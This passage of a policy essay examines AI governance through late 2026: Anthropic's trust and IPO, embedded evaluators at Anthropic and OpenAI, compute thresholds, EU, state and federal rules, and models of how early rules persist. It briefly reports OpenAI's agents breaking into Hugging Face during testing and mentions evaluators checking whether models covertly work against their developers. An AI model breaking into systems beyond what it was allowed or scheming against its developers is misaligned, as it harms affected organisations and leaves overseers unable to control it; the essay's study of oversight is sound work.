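Public investors can therefore do little to the Trust. Somebody who bought a fifth of all the Class A shares would have about 10 per cent of the general votes, and the founders could outvote all the other shareholders together. But the founders may be able to overrule the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes from the filing that they can if the employees join them. He also thinks the trustees look like people chosen to oversee a company, not like specialists in AI safety.

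Anthropic seems to have learned from the critics and closed the gap they had found, but it could have given the 50.1 per cent to the trustees if its only aim had been to keep investors from overruling the Trust. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the filing calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may be right about themselves, but most founders would say the same, and an independent trust was meant to avoid relying on founders' opinions of themselves. Records of whether the trustees asked for this arrangement or merely put up with it would help to show how far self-interest, rather than learning, shaped it.

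The founders were at least looking well beyond the next few years. Under the filing, once most of them have left and their special share has ended, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower.

The Trust has had one effect that probably nobody foresaw in 2023. Because the trustees choose most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. Boards usually keep management off such committees, so the Trust, which was meant to make the board more independent, has helped give management a role in nominating directors.

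The shares began trading in November, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The listing is only weeks old, so little can be known about its long-run effects. But votes may matter less than they appear to. The trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to act through the directors they choose. OpenAI's board had that power in 2023 but still lost to employees with valuable stakes and an investor ready to hire them. Anthropic's employees also own stock, and the company has committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power. The Trust's strength will remain unknown until the trustees want something that would lower the share price.

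### Letting outsiders in

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most powerful models, after the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic. He promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give its evaluators "employee-like access".

Until then, outside experts had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators would need to see how a company trains its models and uses them internally.

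Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was a doubtful choice. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, it was the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. Several evaluators had urged in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) also lists independence among the things an evaluator needs. It announces that a six-member team from METR has started to receive employee-like access, with company laptops and office space.

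OpenAI took longer and started badly. In October it dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models covertly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

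The terms at the two companies differ considerably.

| | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI, with its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to employees | As with a colleague, except on listed subjects | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone not already approved |
| Internal systems | Broadly those that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Material selected for each assessment, without the internal messaging system |
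| Publishing | Without approval, apart from redactions in listed categories | After OpenAI has redacted confidential information |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its own work as essential.

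OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, by the ordinary meaning of his words. An employee on a safety team can read the company's internal messages and walk over to any colleague's desk. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, makes much the same point in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed employees, calls the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI is quietly taking back. The company answers that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but notes that OpenAI ties them to the voluntary White House Accord of late September without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

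Anthropic has come closer, at least by its own description, but much can still depend on redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help competitors go faster. He also said that the assessment began earlier and is separate from the embedded evaluators' work. The new agreement seems to limit redactions to narrower categories, so a similar report under those terms would be a good comparison.

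Access is only part of what the companies promised. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, warned that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on real decisions. To count as keeping their pledges, then, both companies would have to renew the arrangements after an evaluator publishes something embarrassing, and at some point delay or change a model because of an evaluator's findings. Until they do, the pledges are weak evidence of commitment, because they were made at the height of a scandal. Apollo's four months at OpenAI end in March 2027 at the earliest, and its two promised reports are to include the questions it was unable to assess.

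## What happened to the rules governments made for AI

While developers wrote and revised their own policies, governments made rules for the same models, often about as quickly. Some rules wrote a specific number into law, others made a company's voluntary practice mandatory, and a few are only signed promises. The oldest date from 2023, so there is some evidence about whether they last but very little about their long-term effects.

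### Two numbers for the size of a model

Compute thresholds depend on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of one) of training text. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses about 37 billion parameters at a time, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

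President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of safety tests. The White House had said in July that it was working on an order, so the drafting took at least three months. The order contained no explanation for the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, probably the strongest model then on sale, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The threshold was about five times higher, and no model known at the time exceeded it.

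A threshold above every existing model put little burden on companies in 2023. As with OpenAI's hundredfold cap on profits, the high number could reflect foresight or a wish to avoid a fight. The drafters did expect the threshold to become outdated. It was to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own definition, which the department would then update regularly. The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

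The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations in negotiations in December 2023. The law presumes that a model above this threshold poses a "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties, though the developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission explained that the figure captured the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The European threshold was therefore just below the strongest model, while the American one was just above it. Neither figure was based on evidence about how much computing makes a model dangerous, because hardly any existed.

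| Rule | Threshold | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | 10²⁵ | In force |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶ | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10²⁶ | Before Congress |

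Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, but legislators kept using its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The latest example is the FRONTIER Act from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which covers only developers training models above that threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This resembles the copying for respectability that sociologists describe. Legislators also have a practical reason to reuse the threshold, since companies would rather deal with one than with several.

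A fixed threshold such as 10²⁶ operations lets more capable models pass beneath it each year, because the computing needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that this requirement halves about every eight months. If that has continued, it has fallen about 25-fold since October 2023, and a model that would have needed 10²⁶ operations then would need only about 4 × 10²⁴ now. The estimate is rough. The fall would be about 170-fold with the shortest plausible halving time, five months, and about sixfold with the longest, fourteen months.

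A fixed threshold also catches more models each year, because developers keep spending more. Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above 10²⁵ by the middle of 2025, while the Commission had one or two in mind. In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. They found that a moving threshold, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 a year.

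Reasoning models have made training compute an even less reliable measure of what a model can do. They write out long intermediate steps before answering and often do better with more time. The computing they use to answer questions does not count as training. The extra training that teaches them to reason does count, but it can be small. On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that matched OpenAI's best public model on several tests of mathematics and programming. V3's training compute was about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, though OpenAI publishes neither figure.

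Critics expected this. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, called compute thresholds "shortsighted" in 2024 because the relation between computing and risk was changing so fast. Governor Gavin Newsom, vetoing California's SB 1047 that September, objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler answered such criticism by treating the threshold as a first filter, used only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Developers know roughly how much computing they will use before training begins, and the filter spares small firms and universities. These are good reasons to have a threshold but weaker reasons to keep the same one for years, because if the filter misses a model such as R1, nothing prompts a closer look.

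The drafters anticipated the problem, since each of these governments provided for revision. The Commission can change its threshold without a new law, and California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. If the drafters misjudged anything, it was probably how readily their successors would use these powers. They foresaw this kind of growing mismatch, as Chinese officials did with the one-child policy, which is evidence against the view that founders simply fail to think about later effects.

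### Rules the EU added late

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. Those used for purposes such as hiring, lending or policing counted as "high-risk" and faced strict requirements. A model with many possible uses had no obvious place in this scheme. Member governments had begun to discuss general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the release made it urgent to decide how to regulate such models. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for binding duties on their developers.

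That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. Two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had warned that binding rules would hold them back. Parliament's negotiators replied that if the law left out the models, small European firms building on them would be responsible for faults that only the original developer could fix. The two sides settled in December after more than 35 hours of talks over three days. They were short of time, because a European election was due in June 2024 and a delay would probably have left the law to a new Parliament.

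Under the compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026, up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on sale before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

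In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause in the rules' main duties. The Commission refused to pause the duties for general-purpose models, but in November 2025 it proposed an "Omnibus" law to delay those for high-risk systems. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. They now start in December 2027 for systems used on their own and in August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices.

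The EU postponed the law's rules for high-risk systems, which it had prepared for years, while the rules for general-purpose models, which it had added late, took effect on time. The high-risk rules depend on detailed technical standards that the European standards bodies had not finished. For general-purpose models, independent experts wrote a code of practice in less than a year, though they missed their own deadline by over two months. The number of organizations affected probably matters too, since a few dozen companies develop large models, while thousands of firms and public offices would have to adapt to the high-risk rules.

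Companies had pressed for the delay, so it could reflect their interests more than anything legislators learned. But the missing standards were a real obstacle, and the Omnibus also tightened the law by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. The ban also had an immediate cause, since users of xAI's chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of such images of women and children the preceding winter.

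The 2021 text is the strongest evidence of misjudgment, because the technology overtook it within nineteen months. The evidence of a short time horizon is mixed. The coming election hurried the negotiators, and some governments were protecting their own young companies, but the duties would begin after many of the negotiators had left office. It is too early to tell whether the rules work as intended, because the Commission has had the power to punish violations for only four months.

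### From company policy to legal duty

Safety frameworks were different, because companies wrote them before any law required them. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. Under the EU's July 2025 code of practice, signatories with systemic-risk models agree to have one. California passed the first state law requiring a framework in September 2025, and New York followed that December.

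California's legislature had passed a stronger bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and would have let the state sue them over serious harm. After Newsom vetoed it, its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, which relies mainly on public disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

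The company still decides most of what the framework promises. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic was therefore free to drop its promise to pause, as long as it published the new version with its reasons. California still requires a policy, but the policies keep changing. Similarly, the old rule for choosing US senators remained after the practice had changed.

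The legal duty does have some force. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the passage was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Before 2026 this would have been an argument about good faith. Now a company can lose money over the exact wording, so its lawyers have a reason to make the next version vaguer or less ambitious, even though the law was meant to make these promises reliable. Comparing frameworks from before and after 2026, clause by clause, would show whether this is happening.

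Other state rules have fared worse. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it with stated reservations, and the legislature then postponed it to June 2026. In May 2026 he signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice, so the original law never took effect. By then xAI and the Justice Department had sued, but no court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, says the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

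Technology companies and the Trump administration have tried to stop states from making such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Trump issued an order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast. The first draft of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June.

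A federal override of state AI laws that ends after three years looks like the modest, temporary rules that scholars of rational design recommend when the future is uncertain. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, thinks that would still be too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel in December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He has a point about new risks, because states could not respond to them until the override ended. The industry argues that fifty sets of definitions would burden small companies most. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the same panel that the real question was whether the country had a consistent national approach.

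The balance has since moved towards the states. Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Illinois already requires safety audits, and California has passed laws on who may carry them out.

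When legislators adopt stricter rules, it is weaker evidence that they have learned something than when companies do, because legislators don't pay for compliance and can gain votes from stricter rules. In one exit poll in November, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

### Federal promises and orders

The US government has mostly preferred agreements to laws. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and eight more joined in September. These included having outsiders test their models before release and protecting the models from theft. The commitments were meant to last until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

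Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on these commitments in 2025, using only what each had made public. The average score was a little over 50 per cent overall and 17 per cent for protecting models from theft. Companies have reasons to keep security measures secret, so they probably did more to prevent theft than their scores suggest, but the secrecy also meant that nobody outside could check. Congress never passed the regulations that were to replace the commitments, which have lasted on paper largely because keeping them there required no action.

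The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 had a more definite cause. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, but withheld it from the public. CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. The order came about eight weeks after the announcement.

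Developers may now give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days and companies had wanted 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours before. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), citing Semafor, says that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, each phoned him overnight and argued that even a voluntary delay would help Chinese competitors.

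Accounts differ on how much the calls changed the order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two versions nearly identical, while Tech Times describes the final one as considerably weaker. Both judgments depend on leaks, because the White House never released the first draft (CBS News, *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*). The shorter review is the clearest difference. Some officials had compared the planned system to drug approval, but both versions ruled out any compulsory licence.

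The National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a test of how well they can attack computer systems instead of a compute threshold. In principle, this suits a worry about hacking better than a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it would catch a small model that was good at hacking. But the test is classified, so outsiders cannot see how capable a model must be to be covered. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported the order but told CBN that so much discretion could let the government punish companies it was quarrelling with, such as Anthropic.

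Defenders had good reason not to wait, because banks and hospitals were running software that Mythos could break into. The order's first deadlines, at 30 days, were for strengthening government systems. Altman said the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to be able to block a release.

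Six weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A review in the last month before release comes too late to prevent this kind of harm, because the model did the damage while its developer was still testing it. The drafters had planned for strangers misusing a finished model because Mythos had made them worry about that. Pierson expects founders to plan this way after a recent scare, although these drafters had very little time to learn better.

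On 29 September, 17 days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies training and deploying the most powerful models should monitor them for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check the monitoring. An outside auditor should then assess the monitoring and the internal checks, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the whole process. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

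Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A voluntary agreement can be ready in days and changed just as easily when the technology changes. The accord states that turning its measures into law may make sense "over time". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sees a legal difficulty in the companies' plan to meet regularly and set standards, because private plaintiffs are already suing them for allegedly coordinating to slow AI down.

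The timing suggests a short horizon, since the midterm elections were five weeks away and AI was unpopular. If the aim was to calm voters, it failed. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, though for many reasons besides AI. But the motive is an inference from the date, and the summer's incidents would have called for some response in any year. Drafts or messages from September would help settle the question of motive.

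### What followed the autumn orders

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the two terms mean the same thing in law. The order changes no company's duties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. If Congress adopted a new definition, existing AI laws could cover some products for the first time and stop covering others.

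The 60 days ended on 28 November. That afternoon Trump complained online that a television presenter kept saying "artificial", and claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make his term mandatory, as Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reported. No proposed definition seems to have become public by early December. The adviser may still have met the deadline, because he had to send the definition only to the president, and the order doesn't say whether anyone else will see it.

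The other promised document is a report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to write the report, which is therefore due around 1 February 2027. Crowell & Moring list three other leaders, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent as members. Four months is a short time for the force to consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others, as it is supposed to do.

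Departments have mostly responded by reorganising. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, partly to deal with Clayton's, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The new task force will coordinate prosecutions and take over the earlier one that challenges state AI laws. A week later the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and gave it a new logo and web address, but its programmes continue unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name seems to have little effect on AI, though it can outlast the president who chose it because changing it back also takes effort.

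### Old enough to judge

Only a few of these rules have existed long enough to say much about the later links.

| Rule | Short horizon | Misjudgment | Persistence | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ threshold | Unclear | Little, since drafters expected it to age | The order no, the number yes | Growing |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Partly | In the 2021 draft that left them out | So far | Too early |
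| EU high-risk duties | No clear evidence | Of how long standards would take | Postponed | Too early |
| Colorado's 2024 law | No clear evidence | Little, since the governor had doubts | No | No time to develop |
| State duty to publish a framework | No clear evidence | Too early | So far | Too early |
| 2023 commitments | Partly | That regulation would follow | On paper | Partly |
| June 2026 order | Yes | Of where the next harm would arise | Too early | Too early |
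| September 2026 accord | Probably | Too early | Too early | Too early |

Biden's order and Colorado's law are the clearest examples of rules that did not last. A new president ended the order, and the law gave way before anyone had to obey it. Neither had time to gain the supporters who make an old institution hard to remove, and companies had not yet arranged their business around them. The EU's rules are harder to change, because the Commission must propose a change and both the Parliament and the member governments must agree to it. Even so, the Omnibus passed within nine months once the Commission wanted it.

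The case for making rules this early doesn't depend on any single scare. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of scholars for advice, and their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew on the histories of the internet, tobacco and energy. They argued that early choices about a technology have lasting effects, including the choice to wait. This is Pierson's reasoning turned into advice. Early rules work best if they produce information that later legislators will need, such as incident reports and published frameworks, and if somebody then uses it.

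California will be among the first to find out whether 10²⁶ is still the right threshold. Its technology department must give its advice by January 1, but that advice does not bind the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change the threshold.

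## Predictions for rules made during fast AI progress

Most of the institutions Pierson studied took decades to show their full effects. People who write rules for AI will probably see the results much sooner, because the technology changes so quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, gives two measures of this pace. Developers had multiplied the computing used in leading training runs by about 4.5 each year since 2010, and better methods were cutting the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Together, these trends have the same effect as increasing computing more than tenfold a year.

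At a steady tenfold a year, the increase is about 38-fold over the 19 months between the EU's first draft and ChatGPT, and about 260-fold over the 29 months that Anthropic's promise to pause lasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth to slow to about fivefold a year over the coming decade, as developers run into limits on power, chips and data. These figures measure inputs to AI, and a model with ten times the computing behind it doesn't change society ten times as much. Still, even fivefold annual growth compounds to a 625-fold increase over a four-year term of office.

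### When the consequences arrive sooner

The invented example of rules A and B shows how fast AI progress could make founders either more careful or less. Rule A gains 10 now but loses 2 every year afterwards, while rule B gains 1 every year, including the first. A founder who gives each year half the weight of the year before prefers A.

Suppose AI speeds things up so much that the yearly effects arrive every month. The founder is as patient as before, but a weight of 0.5 per year is about 0.944 per month (0.5^(1/12)), so the next few losses count almost in full. The weights of all the later effects add up to about 16.8 instead of 1, and the founder now prefers B. But competition may shorten the founder's horizon too. If rivals release new models so often that next month matters only as much as next year once did, the monthly weight falls to 0.5 and the founder prefers A again.

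| Effects arrive | Weight on each further step | Value of rule A | Value of rule B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | A |
| Monthly, same impatience | 0.944 | −23.6 | 17.8 | B |
| Monthly, horizon shortened equally | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | A |

The choice depends on how much the effects speed up relative to how much the horizon shrinks. If impatience does not change, the founder switches to B once the effects arrive about 2.4 times as fast. If the effects arrive monthly, competition makes the founder choose A again only if an effect a year away keeps less than about 3 per cent of its weight.

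Elected politicians should therefore become somewhat more careful about AI, because faster progress brings forward the results of their decisions but not the next election. If the results appear within a year, voters can still hold the person responsible to account. Company founders have no fixed term, and a rival's next release may be only weeks away, so their horizons are more likely to shrink as results arrive sooner. If this is right, companies will loosen their own rules sooner than legislatures loosen laws. But politicians can adopt the companies' horizon if they think their country is in a race, as Trump may have done when he called off the signing of his AI order in May 2026.

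The example also assumes, unrealistically, that every effect speeds up equally. Nineteen years passed before the European Court made the equal-pay article enforceable in national courts, and faster computers would hardly have shortened the wait for a suitable case. Harms that work through courts, careers or schooling will take about as long to appear as they do now. A founder busy with the effects that arrive every month may give them even less attention.

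### Whether forecasts get worse

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would have happened if a century of discoveries, from 1925 to 2025, had arrived in ten years. Governments would have founded the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than eight months. Thirty newly independent states would have written constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real one, thought a decision within a day would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

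In a second version, technology moves at its historical speed but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This is closer to the real difficulty, because faster machines don't make negotiators and judges think faster. Neither version shows that technology will accelerate this much. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue separately that it probably will, because the research work that AI systems can do is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research grows by about 4 per cent.

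How much harder forecasting becomes depends on why long-range forecasts fail. If errors grow with the amount of change between a rule and its effects, a tenfold acceleration would make next year as hard to predict as the next decade is today. If they grow mainly with elapsed time, because governments fall and leaders retire, a one-year forecast should remain about as good as it is now. AI's short record fits the first explanation better. Within two years, OpenAI's founders had proved wrong about money, and within six weeks, the drafters of Trump's June order had proved wrong about where the next harm would arise.

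In *Foundations for the Future* (2021), AI policy researcher Charlotte Stix applied Pierson's ideas to AI agencies before most of these rules existed. Stix pointed out that experts disagreed so much about how AI would develop that nobody could say which kind of governance it would need, yet the agencies would be hard to change once founded. ChatGPT's release about fourteen months later upset the EU's plans in roughly this way.

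Founders have to predict how companies and the public will react, as well as how the technology will progress. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies will redesign products to fit legal categories, for example by splitting a high-risk system into parts that each escape the rules. This working paper offers no data, but most subjects in the voting experiments made the mistake it warns about. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises forecasts that simply extend current trends, because people who expect powerful AI may organise against it and change its course. Merton made the same point about Marx's forecast.

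AI itself might improve the forecasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect systems that outperform the best human forecasters and help governments anticipate a policy's effects. People could come to trust such a system by checking many of its predictions. But they can check a forecast about next month far sooner than one about a court's influence in twenty years, so an excellent record on short-term forecasts may be weak evidence of accuracy on long-term ones.

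An AI adviser would probably help most with the errors seen in the laboratory. It could remind a minister that companies will react to a new rule, or that last year's law has not yet had time to work. It would not help with a founder who foresees a distant harm and doesn't care, as David Stockman did with the pension shortfall of 2010. Politicians often choose human advisers for their loyalty, and could choose AI advisers the same way. The companies best able to build AI forecasters are also among those that would have to follow the rules. Brennan and Buchanan argue that people make fairer rules when they are uncertain about their own future. If they are right, a tool that predicted exactly how each party would fare might make a fair agreement harder to reach.

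### Time to learn before a rule hardens

When a rule's effects appear faster, lawmakers get evidence sooner but still need time to act on it. Suppose people must see five rounds of effects before they recognise that a rule is bad, and lawmakers then need a year to replace it. Suppose also that after eight rounds, so many people depend on the rule that nobody can remove it. If each round takes a year, lawmakers recognise the problem after five years and replace the rule after six, two years before it becomes impossible to remove. If each round takes a month, they recognise the problem after five months but wouldn't be ready to replace the rule until month 17, nine months too late.

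This result assumes that dependence on a rule grows as fast as the technology. If it grows only as fast as people change their habits, the rule still takes eight years to become hard to change, and lawmakers can replace it with more than six years to spare. So far, AI rules look more like the second case. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without great difficulty, and Colorado replaced its law before anyone had to obey it. Dependence could grow faster if companies build data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars around a particular rule, as American families once bought houses around the road network.

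International bodies are the slowest to correct. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. The first round of tariff cuts under the GATT took eight months in 1947, but the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 and involved 125 parties, took 91 months. They also warn that a central body gives lobbyists a single target, and that the features that keep it stable can stop it adapting to problems outside its original task. It may also discredit better proposals by failing publicly, or block them by surviving without being much use.

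Cihon and colleagues don't conclude that many small bodies are always better than a central one. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace the chemicals that damaged it with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Because nobody had authority over environmental treaties as a whole, governments took almost three decades to agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons. A central body might have noticed the conflict earlier. Cihon and colleagues advise watching whether the existing AI bodies begin to coordinate on their own, and giving any central body ways to adapt, such as periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses.

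### Whether early rules matter

One could argue that these rules hardly matter because they will soon be replaced. If lawmakers have a 30 per cent chance each year of replacing an AI rule, only about 17 per cent of such rules will last five years and 3 per cent ten. Later lawmakers will know more about AI and may have better AI to help them, so they could write new rules from scratch.

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a strong form of this view, which says that people should focus on the safety of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and then let it solve everything else. They agree in part, since extra money spent today on searching for drugs by hand may achieve little if AI will soon do the same work far faster. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* disputes a broader form, which holds that we can't predictably improve the distant future except by preventing human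 extinction.

Some opportunities, however, close early. The last major international agreement on outer space has governed it almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to negotiate new space agreements by about 2027. Treaties take years to negotiate, even with clever advisers. Rivals will also make some bargains only while neither knows who will win. For instance, the United States and China might promise now that whichever first builds superintelligence will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty, but the winner would have no reason to offer this afterwards.

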